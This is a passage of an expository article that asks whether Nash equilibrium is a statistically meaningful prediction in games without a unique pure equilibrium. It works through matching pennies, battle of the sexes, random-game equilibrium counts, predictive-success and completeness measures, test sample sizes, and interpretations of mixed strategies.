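# Is Nash equilibrium a statistically meaningful prediction when a game has no pure equilibrium or several equilibria?

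## What Nash's theorem guarantees, and three ways a game can lack a definite equilibrium

Game theory studies decisions in which each person's result depends on what the others do. Its standard prediction is the Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash. This is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Economists use it to forecast prices in markets where a few firms compete, and researchers have applied it to arms races, road traffic and penalty kicks in football.

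When a game has a single equilibrium in which every player takes one definite action, the prediction is fairly clear, and so is the evidence that would count against it. Many games are different: some have an equilibrium only in probabilities, others have several equilibria, and a few have none. Whether equilibrium analysis still yields what a statistician would call a prediction in those games depends first on what Nash proved and on how often such games arise.

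### Players, payoffs and best responses

Osborne's textbook chapter *Nash Equilibrium* (2004) defines a game by its players, the actions available to each, and each player's preferences over the combinations of actions. A two-player game can be written as a table. One player picks a row and the other picks a column, each without knowing the other's choice, and the cell where the two meet lists their payoffs, the row player's first. An action is a best response if no other action gives the player a higher payoff against what the others are doing. A pure equilibrium is a cell in which each player's action is a best response to the other's.

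Players may also randomise by using a mixed strategy, which assigns a probability to each action. When any player randomises, players compare actions by their expected payoff, the average payoff weighted by the probabilities. A mixed equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which at least one player randomises.

The pure equilibria of a game depend only on how each player ranks the outcomes, so changing the payoffs without changing their order leaves the pure equilibria the same. The probabilities in a mixed equilibrium also depend on how large the payoffs are relative to one another. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, therefore also assumes that people rank gambles by expected payoff, but concedes that answers to hypothetical questions about very large sums often violate this assumption.

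### What Nash proved

Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomize over their actions. A finite game has finitely many players, each with finitely many actions.

The proof uses a rule that adjusts any set of mixed strategies, one per player. For each player and each action, the rule calculates how much the player would gain by switching to that action, counting a loss as zero. It adds these gains to the player's existing probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, which shifts weight toward the more profitable actions. At least one action the player currently uses does no better than the player's average, so its gain is zero. If any other action has a gain, rescaling lowers the zero-gain action's probability. The strategies therefore stay the same only if no player can gain by switching, which is the definition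 of an equilibrium. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a standard result in topology, guarantees that at least one set of strategies stays the same.

Nash's proof establishes that an equilibrium exists but gives no way of reaching it. Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, call the proof "famously nonconstructive" and point out that the adjustment process inside it does not converge to an equilibrium. Whether real players converge is a question for experiments and theories of learning. The theorem also leaves open how many equilibria there are and whether any of them is pure. Wilson and Harsanyi showed in the early 1970s that almost every finite game has a finite and odd number of equilibria, as Mimun, Quattropani and Scarsini (2022) recount in *Best-Response Dynamics in Two-Person Random Games with Correlated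 Payoffs*. A game with two pure equilibria will therefore nearly always have a third equilibrium.

Nash said a game had a "solution" only if its equilibria were interchangeable, meaning that if each player picks a strategy from a different equilibrium, the resulting combination is still an equilibrium. Two-person zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, always meet this condition, but many other games do not. One example in Nash's 1951 article has two pure equilibria and a mixed one. Nash labels it "unsolvable" but remarks that empirical tests "show a tendency toward" one of the pure equilibria, which his theory does not single out.

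### Matching pennies, battle of the sexes and the largest number

"No certain equilibrium" can describe three different situations in a game, and each poses a different problem for prediction.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The row player wins a dollar if the sides match, and the column player wins it if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
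| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

In every cell, one player loses a dollar and would have done better by showing the other side of the coin, so there is no pure equilibrium. To find the mixed equilibrium, let q be the probability that the column player shows heads. The row player's expected payoff is q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 from heads and 1 − 2q from tails. If q is above one half, the row player's only best response is to always show heads. The column player would then do best by always showing tails, which contradicts q being above one half. A q below one half leads to a similar contradiction, so q must be 1/2. The same reasoning with the column player's payoffs shows that the row player must also show heads half the time. Each of the four cells then has probability 1/4, and both players have an expected payoff of zero.

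Nash equilibrium does give a probability for every outcome in matching pennies, but the players' motive for mixing is peculiar. Osborne points out that once the column player is mixing evenly, every choice is equally good for the row player, including playing heads every time.

In battle of the sexes, which Osborne renames "Bach or Stravinsky?", two people want to go to a concert together but disagree about which one. The row player prefers Bach and the column player prefers Stravinsky, but each would rather go to the other's choice together than to their own choice alone.

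| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Both cells in which the players meet are pure equilibria, since a player who switches alone gets zero. For the mixed equilibrium, suppose the column player goes to Bach with probability q. The row player expects 2q from Bach and 1 − q from Stravinsky, and is willing to mix only if these are equal, so q = 1/3. If the row player goes to Bach with probability p, the column player expects p from Bach and 2(1 − p) from Stravinsky, so p = 2/3. Each player thus goes to the concert he or she prefers with probability 2/3. They meet with probability 2/9 + 2/9 = 4/9, which is less than half the time. Each player's expected payoff is 2/3, less than either would get in either pure equilibrium. The mixing probabilities also depend on the size of the payoffs. If each 2 in the table is replaced by a 3, the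 pure equilibria stay the same, but the probability that each player goes to the preferred concert rises from 2/3 to 3/4.

Nash's theorem guarantees at least one equilibrium, but battle of the sexes has three, so a forecaster who knows the payoffs exactly still has three incompatible forecasts. The equilibria are also not interchangeable in Nash's sense. If the row player follows the Bach equilibrium and the column player follows the Stravinsky one, they end up at different concerts, which is not an equilibrium. Choosing among the three requires a further principle of equilibrium selection.

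The third situation requires an infinite game. Two players each write down a whole number, the larger number wins a prize worth 1, and a tie splits the prize. No pair of numbers is an equilibrium, because a player who has not won outright could have written a larger one. There is no mixed equilibrium either. Whatever probabilities the opponent uses, a player can bring the chance of winning as close to 1 as desired by writing a large enough number. In equilibrium each player would therefore have to expect a payoff of at least 1, which is impossible because the two payoffs add up to 1. Nash's theorem does not apply because each player has infinitely many actions. If the rules cap the numbers at 100, the game becomes finite, and its only equilibrium is for both players to write 100.

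Khan, Pedersen and Stinchcombe, however, prove in *All Games Have Equilibria in Finitely Additive Strategies* that any game with bounded payoffs has an equilibrium if players may use a looser kind of probability, called finitely additive. Under it, each number can have probability zero while the whole numbers together have probability one. An equilibrium then formally exists, but a strategy that gives zero probability to every number a person could write down is of little use for forecasting what people write. For applied work, the largest-number game is mostly a lesson about modelling. Real contests have limits, and a model with no equilibrium may have left them out.

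### How often small games have no pure equilibrium, or two

The first two situations arise in finite games and are common. One way to measure their frequency is to draw payoffs at random. Suppose each of the eight payoffs in a 2×2 table is an independent draw from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. The pure equilibria depend only on the players' best responses. The row player has one best response to Left and one to Right, each equally likely to be Top or Bottom, which makes four possible patterns. The column player also has four, and all sixteen combinations are equally likely.

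In two of a player's four patterns, the same action is the best response whatever the other player does, so it is dominant. At least one player has a dominant action in twelve of the sixteen combinations. Each of these has exactly one pure equilibrium, in which that player takes the dominant action and the other plays the single best response to it. In the remaining four combinations, neither player has a dominant action, and each player's best responses lie on one of the table's two diagonals (Top-Left and Bottom-Right, or Top-Right and Bottom-Left). In two of these four, both players' best responses lie on the same diagonal, and both of its cells are pure equilibria, as in battle of the sexes. In the other two, they lie on different diagonals, so there is no pure equilibrium, as in matching pennies.

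Therefore, 1/8 of random 2×2 games have no pure equilibrium, 3/4 have one and 1/8 have two, so a quarter lack a single definite equilibrium. The games with two pure equilibria also have a mixed one, so the average number of equilibria, pure and mixed, is 7/8 × 1 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.25.

### Larger games and the Poisson limit

The proportions get worse with more actions. Suppose the row player has m actions and the column player has n. A given cell is the best of m for the row player with probability 1/m and the best of n for the column player with probability 1/n, so it is an equilibrium with probability 1/(mn). Since there are mn cells, the expected number of pure equilibria is exactly one, whatever the size of the table, as Bárány, Vempala and Vetta (2007) observe in *Nash Equilibria in Random Games*.

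The number of equilibria averages one, and its distribution depends on how the cells are related. Two cells in the same row or column cannot both be equilibria, because one of them must be better for the player who can move between them. Two cells that share neither a row nor a column are independent. In a large table nearly all pairs are independent, and each cell is very unlikely to be an equilibrium, so the number of equilibria approaches a Poisson distribution, as counts of rare events with many chances to occur do. With mean 1, the probability of k equilibria is e⁻¹/k!, so the probability of none is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent.

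Dresher (1968), in *Probability of a Pure Equilibrium Point in n-Person Games*, written at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, reached the 37 percent by direct counting. For two players the probability of at least one pure equilibrium is the alternating sum, over t = 1, 2, 3 and so on, of

C(m,t) × C(n,t) × t! / (mn)^t,

where C(m,t) is the number of ways to choose t rows out of m. The numerator counts the ways to place t cells with no two in the same row or column, and the denominator supplies the probability that all t are equilibria. For a 2×2 game the sum is 1 − 1/8 = 7/8, in agreement with the split above. As the table grows, the term for t approaches 1/t!, and the sum approaches 1 − 1/e. Dresher credits the two-player formula to Goldberg, Goldman and Newman and extends the limit to any number of players. The same counting yields the full split for square tables:

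| Actions per player | No pure equilibrium | Exactly one | Two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.5% | 75.0% | 12.5% |
| 3 | 21.4% | 58.0% | 20.6% |
| 10 | 32.8% | 41.0% | 26.1% |
| Limit | 36.8% | 36.8% | 26.4% |

Mimun and colleagues attribute the Poisson limit to Powers (1990) and the exact distribution for finite tables to Stanford (1995). *On the number of pure strategy Nash equilibria in random games* (Rinott and Scarsini, 2000) covers the case in which the number of players grows instead of the number of actions. With independent payoffs, the limit is the same.

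Dresher took the result as good news. The memorandum explains that decision-makers dislike mixed strategies because using one means leaving the decision to chance, so it would be convenient if they were seldom needed. The preface even suggests that with many strategies a mixed one is "rarely" optimal. That overstates the 63 percent result, since more than a third of large random games have no pure equilibrium. Another quarter have at least two, and only about 37 percent have exactly one.

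### Counting the mixed equilibria too

Pure equilibria are a small part of the total. *The Expected Number of Nash Equilibria of a Normal Form Game* (McLennan, 2005) gives a formula for the average number of equilibria in which each player mixes over a chosen set of actions. The formula multiplies the expected number of such equilibria if the players had only those actions by the probability that such an equilibrium survives when their other actions are restored. For two players with k actions each, the first factor is (1/4)^(k − 1), which shrinks fast as k grows. But the number of ways to choose k actions for each player grows fast, and in large games this growth outweighs the decline.

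McLennan and Berg (2005), in *Asymptotic expected number of Nash equilibria of two-player normal form games*, worked out the resulting growth for two players, and Roberts, in *Nash equilibria of Cauchy-random zero-sum and coordination matrix games*, refined their estimate. With independent, normally distributed payoffs, the average number of equilibria rises by nearly a third with each action added for both players. A 100×100 game has about 298 billion equilibria on average, of which one, on average, is pure. In most of them, each player mixes over roughly 32 of the 100 actions. A minority of games with enormous numbers of equilibria can pull these averages up. Still, we shouldn't assume that a large game without a pure equilibrium will usually have a single mixed equilibrium to serve as its prediction, as matching pennies does.

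Some mixed equilibria are simple. Bárány and colleagues show that a large random game very probably has an equilibrium in which each player mixes over just two actions. In an n×n game with normally distributed payoffs, the chance that no such equilibrium exists is at most of order 1/log n. They were studying computation, and their result means that a simple search usually finds an equilibrium quickly. It gives no reason to think that players would settle on that equilibrium.

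### Games that people face are not random draws

All of these figures depend on how the games are drawn at random. Mimun and colleagues say it is not clear what a natural probability measure would be, and most of the literature uses independent payoffs without ties because they are tractable. But the games that firms, drivers and voters face have structured payoffs, and even mild structure changes the figures considerably.

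A game is symmetric if the two players have the same actions and would have the same payoffs if they swapped places. *The Limit Distribution of Pure Strategy Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games* gives the limiting probability of at least one pure equilibrium in these games as about 78 percent, compared with 63 percent without symmetry. A symmetric 2×2 game always has a pure equilibrium. If neither cell in which the players choose the same action is an equilibrium, each action must be the best response to the other, so the cells in which they choose different actions are equilibria.

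Ties between payoffs have an even larger effect. In *On the number of pure Nash equilibria in random two-person games*, Kultti, Salonen and Vartiainen (2010) let players have several best responses, with every pattern of best responses equally likely. They found that the probability of a pure equilibrium approaches one as the game grows. For games with many players and two actions each, *Pure Nash Equilibria and Best-Response Dynamics in Random Games* (2019) proves that any positive probability of ties makes the number of pure equilibria grow exponentially in the number of players.

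Near-ties have a similar effect. Pradelski and Tarbush (2025), in *Pure ε-equilibrium in random games*, count a combination of actions as an approximate equilibrium if no player could gain more than some small amount ε by switching. However small ε is, the probability that a random game has such an approximate pure equilibrium goes to 1 as the number of players grows. This happens because a large game contains many combinations in which all players but one are giving their best response and the last is giving the second-best, and in at least one of these the last player's loss will almost surely be below ε. In games with many players, the 37 percent without a pure equilibrium therefore depends on the assumption that players will switch for even the smallest gain.

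The number of pure equilibria depends most on how the players' interests are related. In a randomly drawn zero-sum game with ten actions per player, the formula that Roberts quotes from Goldman's 1957 work gives a pure equilibrium about once in 9,200 draws. Such a game almost surely has exactly one equilibrium, which is almost always mixed. If both players instead receive the same payoff in every cell, the cell with the highest payoff is always a pure equilibrium, and a 10×10 game has on average 100/19, or about 5.3, pure equilibria.

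Potential games extend that guarantee to players whose payoffs differ. A game has a potential if each cell can be given a number such that, whenever one player switches alone, that player's payoff changes by the same amount as the number. The cell with the highest number must be a pure equilibrium, since a profitable switch would lead to a higher one. Models in which drivers choose among congested roads are potential games. Battle of the sexes is too, with a potential of 2 in both cells where the pair meet, 1 in the cell where each goes to his or her own favourite, and 0 in the last. Matching pennies cannot have a potential, because a chain of profitable switches leads through all four cells and back to the start, and the number would have to rise at every step.

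A modeller who knows that a game has a potential can thus rule out the matching-pennies problem, but is more likely to face the battle-of-the-sexes one. Rinott and Scarsini allowed the players' payoffs within a cell to be correlated and found that the number of pure equilibria in large games goes to zero if the correlation is negative and grows without limit if it is positive. Mimun and colleagues calculate the exact expected number of pure equilibria when the players' payoffs coincide in each cell with probability p and are independent otherwise. With K actions each, it is pK²/(2K − 1) + (1 − p). If the payoffs coincide in only one cell in ten and each player has 100 actions, there are about six pure equilibria on average.

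## What would make an equilibrium prediction statistically meaningful

A prediction can be statistically meaningful in four senses. It may rule out some data that could have occurred. It may assign a probability to every outcome, so that an analyst can calculate the likelihood (the probability of the observed data if the theory is true). It may contain unknown quantities, such as the players' payoffs, that an analyst can estimate from data. Or it may predict new data better than a simple benchmark, such as random guessing. In matching pennies and battle of the sexes, a theory can meet one of these standards and fail another.

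### Probabilities in matching pennies

The equilibrium of matching pennies gives each of the four cells a probability of 1/4, so the likelihood of any record of play is easy to calculate. No cell has probability zero, so a single play can neither confirm nor refute the equilibrium. Testing the frequencies it predicts takes many plays. If the row player showed heads in 90 of 120 rounds, that would be strong evidence against the equilibrium, because 120 tosses of a fair coin give a count that far from 60 less than once in ten million times.

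An analyst can also use the equilibrium to estimate an unknown payoff. Suppose the row player wins x dollars instead of one when both coins show heads, and all other payoffs stay the same. The row player is then willing to mix only if the column player shows heads with probability 2/(x + 3). If the column player shows heads 40 percent of the time, x must be 2. Once the analyst uses the column player's frequency to estimate x, that frequency can no longer refute the equilibrium, because every frequency between zero and one fits some value of x. The row player's frequency can still refute it, because the column player's payoffs have not changed and the row player should therefore show heads half the time whatever x is.

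With the original payoffs, the equilibrium cannot beat a random guess, because it is the same forecast.

### Restrictions in battle of the sexes

In battle of the sexes, the two pure equilibria rule out the cells in which the players fail to meet. The mixed equilibrium gives all four cells positive probability, so no single play can contradict a prediction that allows all three equilibria. This prediction is set-valued because the theory doesn't assign probabilities to the three equilibria. It therefore gives no single probability that the players meet at the Bach concert, and an analyst can't compute the likelihood of the data without adding a rule for choosing among the equilibria.

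A set-valued prediction can still be wrong. Different pairs may settle on different equilibria, and *Discerning Solution Concepts* (2019) points out that the overall distribution of outcomes can be any mixture of the equilibrium distributions. In the mixed equilibrium, both people go to their own favourite concert with probability 4/9 and both go to the other's favourite with probability 1/9. In the pure equilibria they always meet. So in every mixture the first kind of miss is four times as common as the second, and misses make up at most 5/9 of all plays. If the two kinds of miss were equally common among a thousand pairs, that would be strong evidence against the theory. However, the theory is consistent with anything from 5 to 95 percent of pairs meeting at Bach.

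Whether an analyst can estimate the payoffs depends on which equilibria the pairs play. If each person's favourite concert is worth x instead of 2 and the pairs play the mixed equilibrium, the first kind of miss is x² times as common as the second, so the analyst can estimate x from the misses. If every pair plays a pure equilibrium, there are no misses, and the analyst can infer only that meeting is better than not meeting.

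### Selten's measure of predictive success

A theory that allows more outcomes will be right more often. Hildebrand, Laing and Rosenthal therefore argued that anyone who evaluates a predicted set, including a set of equilibria, should look at its precision as well as its error rate. The economist Reinhard Selten put the two into one number. Selten (1991), in *Properties of a measure of predictive success*, studied the measure

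m = r − a,

where r is the hit rate, the share of observations that fall inside the predicted set, and a is the area, the share of all possible outcomes that the set contains. Suppose a game has nine possible outcomes, and a theory allows three of them and is right 60 percent of the time. Its score is 0.60 − 0.33 = 0.27. A theory that allows everything has a hit rate of 1 and an area of 1, so it scores zero, and so on average does a set of outcomes picked blindly if all outcomes are equally common.

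Selten derived the difference r − a from a list of axioms and compared it with two other measures, r/a and (r − a)/(1 − a). The ratio r/a is highest for a theory that predicts only the most common outcome, and (r − a)/(1 − a) is highest for one that rules out only the rarest. Adding an outcome to the predicted set raises r − a whenever that outcome occurs more often than average, which in the example means more than one time in nine. So r − a is highest for a theory that predicts all the outcomes with above-average frequency, which seems closer to what people want from a theory that predicts a set.

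In battle of the sexes, the pure equilibria allow two of the four cells. If 70 percent of pairs meet, the prediction's score, r − a, is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Adding the mixed equilibrium allows all four cells, so the score falls to zero whatever the pairs do. The equilibrium of matching pennies also scores zero, although it gives exact probabilities, because r − a depends only on which outcomes the equilibrium makes possible.

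The measure has other weaknesses. *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* (2025) describes two models that each allow half of the possible patterns of behaviour and so have the same area, even though only one captures a clear regularity. Einsiedler (2026) notes in *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* that the area is zero for any theory expressed as an equation with a few free parameters, however many patterns the equation can come close to. The mixtures of equilibria in battle of the sexes have the same defect. They fill no volume in the space of possible frequencies because they require an exact four-to-one ratio, and real data would almost never match them exactly. Goeree and García-Pola (2023) avoid this in *S Equilibrium* with a theory that lets the researcher adjust the size of the predicted sets.

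### Completeness

For the standard of beating a benchmark, Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, propose a measure they call completeness, the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (naive error − model error) / (naive error − lowest achievable error).

The naive error is the error of a crude rule, such as guessing at random. The lowest achievable error is the error of the best possible rule based on the available information, here the payoffs of the game. A model that predicts only as well as the crude rule has a completeness of 0, and one that reaches the lowest achievable error has a completeness of 1.

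An earlier version, *Measuring the Completeness of Theories* (2019), explains how to estimate the lowest achievable error. For each game, the researchers find the action people chose most often in one part of the data and use it to predict choices in the rest. This requires many observations of each game. Their data were 16,660 choices by people playing a game for the first time, in 359 games with three actions per player and no dominated action. Random guessing is wrong two thirds of the time, and this method was wrong 41 percent of the time. A theory that was wrong half the time would still have a completeness of about (66.7 − 50)/(66.7 − 41), or 65 percent.

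In matching pennies, the equilibrium makes the same prediction as the naive rule, so its completeness is zero if the players are at all predictable. If they play like fair coins, no rule can predict better, and the formula gives zero divided by zero. Battle of the sexes has three equilibria, which can't be scored together because completeness is defined only for a single forecast. An analyst can pick the equilibrium that fits best, but must then score it on data not used to choose it.

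Even with that precaution, high completeness may mean only that a model is flexible enough to fit almost anything. Researchers therefore pair it with restrictiveness, which *Theory as data compression* (2026) describes as a measure of how well a model can approximate artificial datasets. A restrictive model approximates most of them badly. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) remarks that a restrictive model is not much use if it fails on real data. Einsiedler goes further and scores theories using parameter values from earlier research, without fitting anything to the new data. In a test on how people value gambles, one leading theory kept 66 percent of its fitted completeness and another kept 3 percent. The same issue arises when a game has several equilibria, because naming the equilibrium in advance is a much harder test than finding afterwards that one of them fits.

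### How many plays a test needs

Suppose the players really do follow an equilibrium, and an observer sees only their actions. Babichenko, Barman and Peretz (2013), in *Empirical Distribution of Equilibrium Play and Its Testing Application*, calculated how many plays the observer needs before the observed frequencies themselves form an approximate equilibrium. Payoffs run from 0 to 1, and ε is again the most that any player could gain by switching. With n players and m actions each, the frequencies form such an equilibrium with probability above 1 − α if the number of plays exceeds

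8(ln m + ln n − ln α − ln ε + ln 8)/ε².

For a 2×2 game with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.05, this is about 7,000 plays. The number grows slowly with the size of the game but quickly with precision. A game with 100 players and 100 actions each would need only about 13,300 plays, while halving ε in the 2×2 game raises the number to about 30,000.

An observer testing whether unknown strategies are in equilibrium has to guard against both wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting them, and the number of plays that guarantees this in the 2×2 game rises to about 74,000. The test checks whether the observed frequencies form an approximate equilibrium. No finite amount of data can separate exact equilibria from all other strategies, because some strategies that are not in equilibrium lie arbitrarily close to ones that are. Babichenko and colleagues therefore require the test to accept exact equilibria and reject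 strategies from which someone could gain more than ε by deviating, and they allow either answer in between. In matching pennies with ε = 0.1, a column player who shows heads 59 percent of the time falls in this middle range.

These numbers are guaranteed to be enough for every game of a given size, so they are very conservative for any particular game. In matching pennies, a direct calculation shows that when both players use their equilibrium strategies, about 130 plays, not 7,000, are enough for the observed frequencies of their actions to form an approximate equilibrium with ε = 0.1.

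Researchers who repeat an ordinary test after every round of a game and stop at the first rejection will reject a true equilibrium far too often. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) solves this problem with an imaginary gambler who bets against equilibrium. After each round, the gambler's wealth rises if some other fixed action would have paid a player more than the action the player took, and falls if it would have paid less. In equilibrium no such action pays more on average, so the gambler's wealth is not expected to grow, and the researchers reject equilibrium if it ever passes a set threshold. They do not need to know which equilibrium the players are in, so the method is useful in games with several equilibria, such as battle of the sexes. But they must know the payoffs, and the method assumes that the rounds are independent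 draws from the same strategies.

### What else a test of equilibrium tests

The experimenter adds assumptions about payoffs and independence to the theory. When the data disagree with the prediction, either the theory or one of these assumptions may be wrong. Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, and economists call it the joint hypothesis problem.

*Testing game theory* (Weibull, 2000) considers a game in which a proposer can split a sum of money 50/50 or offer a 90/10 split in the proposer's own favour. The responder can accept the 90/10 split or reject it, in which case both get nothing. If people care only about their own money, the proposer should offer 90/10 and the responder should accept. This prediction combines five hypotheses: the responder prefers 10 to nothing, and acts on that preference; the proposer knows both of these things, prefers 90 to 50, and acts on that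 preference. In experiments with similar games, many proposers offer a sizable share and many responders reject small ones. Early researchers concluded that the equilibrium concept they were testing, a stricter version of Nash equilibrium for games with successive moves, had failed. Weibull replies that they had rejected only the combination of hypotheses, and that the first hypothesis was already known to be false for many people. If the responder would rather have nothing than accept 10, equilibrium predicts a 50/50 split.

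Errors in the assumed payoffs are especially a problem for mixed equilibria, because the equilibrium probabilities depend on the size of the payoffs. Experimenters can reduce this problem by using games with only two results, winning or losing, in which attitudes to risk make no difference. Tests can also mislead when a player's choices depend on earlier rounds. For example, a player might show heads half the time in the long run but repeat the previous choice three times out of four. Over 120 rounds, a standard test at the 5 percent level would reject the fifty-fifty frequency about a quarter of the time. An experimenter would then wrongly conclude that the player prefers one side of the coin, when the player actually departs from equilibrium by repeating choices too often.

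Defenders of a theory can use the joint hypothesis to explain away failed tests. Smith (2002), in *Method in Experiment*, considers the common complaint that an experiment failed to find equilibrium because the stakes were too low. If the experimenter raises the stakes and equilibrium fails again, the critic can ask for still higher stakes, so no experiment can ever refute the theory. If equilibrium appears at some level of stakes, the experimenter has found a level that the theory did not specify. Smith thinks testing can still make progress, because experimenters can vary the disputed condition in new experiments and learn over time which conditions matter.

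### Why a passed test is weak evidence

Goeree and García-Pola point out that even when a theory predicts a single frequency, a test will not reject it over a range of results. In 120 rounds of matching pennies, a standard test at the 5 percent level does not reject equilibrium if a player shows heads anywhere from 50 to 70 times. If the player's true probability of showing heads is 55 percent, the test's statistical power, its probability of rejecting equilibrium, is only about one in five. Raising the power to 80 percent would take about 780 rounds. A report that the data "do not reject" equilibrium therefore means little unless it also states how large a departure the test could have detected.

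More data would not settle the matter, because other theories may make the same prediction. People who pick a side without thinking about their opponent would also show heads about half the time. Smith gives an example from auctions in which the highest bidder wins and pays the bid. In experiments, people bid close to a fixed proportion of what the item is worth to them, which fits an equilibrium among bidders who dislike risk. It fits equally well if bidders misjudge their chances of winning, or if they both dislike risk and misjudge their chances.

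After a theory passes a test, Smith advises making the next one more severe. In matching pennies, an experimenter could double the row player's prize for matching on heads. Equilibrium then predicts that the column player will show heads 40 percent of the time, while column players who choose without thinking about their opponent should still show heads half the time.

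## What a mixed equilibrium says that people do

A frequency test of matching pennies assumes that the equilibrium probabilities describe how often people show each side of the coin. Game theorists disagree about whether they do, because a player in a mixed equilibrium has no obvious motive to follow those probabilities.

### The indifference problem

Each player's equilibrium probabilities are the ones that make the other player indifferent, yet the column player gains nothing by keeping the row player indifferent. The difficulty can be put as an argument with four premises:

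1. In a mixed equilibrium, all the actions a player uses have the same expected payoff. If one of them paid less than another, the player could gain by using it less.
2. The expected payoff of a mixed strategy is the average of the payoffs of its actions, so every way of mixing equally good actions is equally good.
3. A player has a reason to choose one strategy over another only if its expected payoff is higher.
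4. We can expect players to use the equilibrium probabilities only if they have a reason to choose them.

It follows that we can't expect players to use the equilibrium probabilities.

The first premise is a standard result, which Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) prove in the textbook chapter *Mixed, Correlated, and Evolutionary Equilibrium*. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen, in *Philosophy of Game Theory*, add that randomising may take time or attention. In matching pennies, if this lowers a player's payoff even slightly, a fixed action is strictly better than a mixture against an opponent who mixes evenly. Neither player would then mix, and since the game has no pure equilibrium, it would have no equilibrium.

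Osborne replies that the problem is not limited to mixed equilibria. In every repeated game, for example, a player is indifferent between the equilibrium strategy and many others. This is true, but it only shows that the problem is more widespread. The more useful replies reject one of the premises, and they lead to different claims about what an observer should see.

### Players who randomise on purpose

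The most literal interpretation is that players choose the probabilities and then use a coin, or some mental equivalent, to pick the action. Poker players sometimes bluff at random, and tax authorities sometimes choose returns to audit at random. In a zero-sum game, players also have a reason to randomize that the third premise omits. An even mix in matching pennies is the only strategy that guarantees an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does, so a cautious player may prefer it even though other strategies do equally well against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy.

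Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that game theorists do not use the word "strategy" consistently with its usual meaning, and gives mixed strategies as one example. As Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen explain his point, a poker player who always bluffs soon becomes predictable, so she is not indifferent between always bluffing and bluffing at random, although a mixed equilibrium requires her to be. In the 1994 chapter, Rubinstein adds that children who play matching pennies with their fingers choose deliberately, by trying to guess what the other child will do. Tax authorities do randomise, but they want taxpayers to know the audit rate and be deterred by it, so he would model the authority as announcing the rate first and the taxpayer as responding.

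Osborne answers that the audit rate is the same whether the authorities and the taxpayer choose at once or the authorities announce the rate first. Suppose that evading tax gains a taxpayer $100 without an audit and loses $300 with one. If both sides choose at once, the authorities must audit a quarter of returns, because only that rate leaves the taxpayer indifferent between evading and complying. If the authorities announce the rate first, a quarter is the lowest rate at which evasion does not pay. The two models give different motives for the same audit rate, so audit records alone could not show which model is right.

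*Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* proposes a model that gives players the missing motive. Each player thinks there is some chance that the opponent will find out his mixed strategy. Suppose a player of matching pennies shows heads with probability p and puts this chance at t. An opponent who finds out p will exploit any bias, which gives the player an average payoff of −|2p − 1|. An opponent who does not find out will mix evenly, which gives the player an average payoff of 0. The player's expected payoff is therefore −t|2p − 1|, so p = 1/2 is strictly best for any positive t, however small.

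A player who distrusts his own probability estimates may also strictly prefer to randomise, contrary to the second premise. If he judges each strategy by its worst case, choosing either heads or tails could lose him a dollar, while tossing a coin has an expected payoff of zero whatever the opponent does. *Mixed strategies and preference for randomization in games with ambiguity averse agents* (Calford, 2020) finds that the weaker this preference is, the more strategies such players can justify. A forecaster would therefore need to know how strong it is.

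Experiments suggest that some people like to randomise. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that this tendency is a stable individual trait that carries over from one kind of task to another. But many of the people who randomised did so even when one option was plainly worse, and they showed no sign of learning to stop. No equilibrium strategy uses such an option, so observing people randomise does not show that they do it for the reasons in the theory.

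If players randomise as the equilibrium requires, each player's own choices should match the equilibrium frequencies. The choices should also be serially independent, meaning that earlier choices don't help predict the next one. An analyst can check both with a long record of a single player's choices.

### Shares of a large population

In his 1950 doctoral thesis, Nash suggested an interpretation called "mass action", in which nobody has to randomise. Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) discussed the thesis at a Nobel seminar, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*. Each role in the game has a large population of players, and one member of each population is drawn at random to play. Players only need to learn from experience how well each action does, without knowing the whole game or reasoning about it at length.

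The equilibrium probabilities are then the shares of a population that play each action. Half of the row players might always show heads and the other half always tails. Osborne points out that this is equivalent to everyone tossing a coin, because a randomly drawn opponent shows heads with probability one half either way. The fourth premise fails because nobody chooses the probabilities, so nobody needs a reason to.

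*Structural Robustness of Large Games* describes a version of matching pennies with k men and k women, in which each man's payoff is the proportion of women he matches and each woman's is the proportion of men she mismatches. Suppose everyone picks a side at random. With 100 women, the share showing heads typically differs from one half by about 5 percentage points, so a man who picked the worse side could raise his payoff by about 0.1 if he switched after seeing the women's choices. With 10,000 women, the typical gain is about 0.01. In a large population, the actual choices are thus very nearly in equilibrium, even after everyone has seen them.

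This interpretation does not by itself explain what keeps the shares in place. When exactly half of the column players show heads, no row player loses by changing habit, so the row players' share could drift. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Lecture 14*, object that anyone who uses this interpretation must specify the evolutionary forces that rule out other steady states. The definition of equilibrium does not establish whether learning supplies such forces, because that depends on how play changes over time. The interpretation also assumes that players detect no pattern linking one person's choices to another's, but two people who meet every day would soon discover each other's habits. Grüne-Yanoff and Lehtinen note that the interpretation does not apply where the players are unique individuals, such as the leaders of two rival states.

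On this interpretation, the frequencies pooled over many players should match the equilibrium, but an individual's frequencies need not. A player who shows heads in all 120 rounds is clearly not choosing heads or tails at random with equal probability, but may well belong to a population in which half the members show heads.

### Small private differences in payoffs

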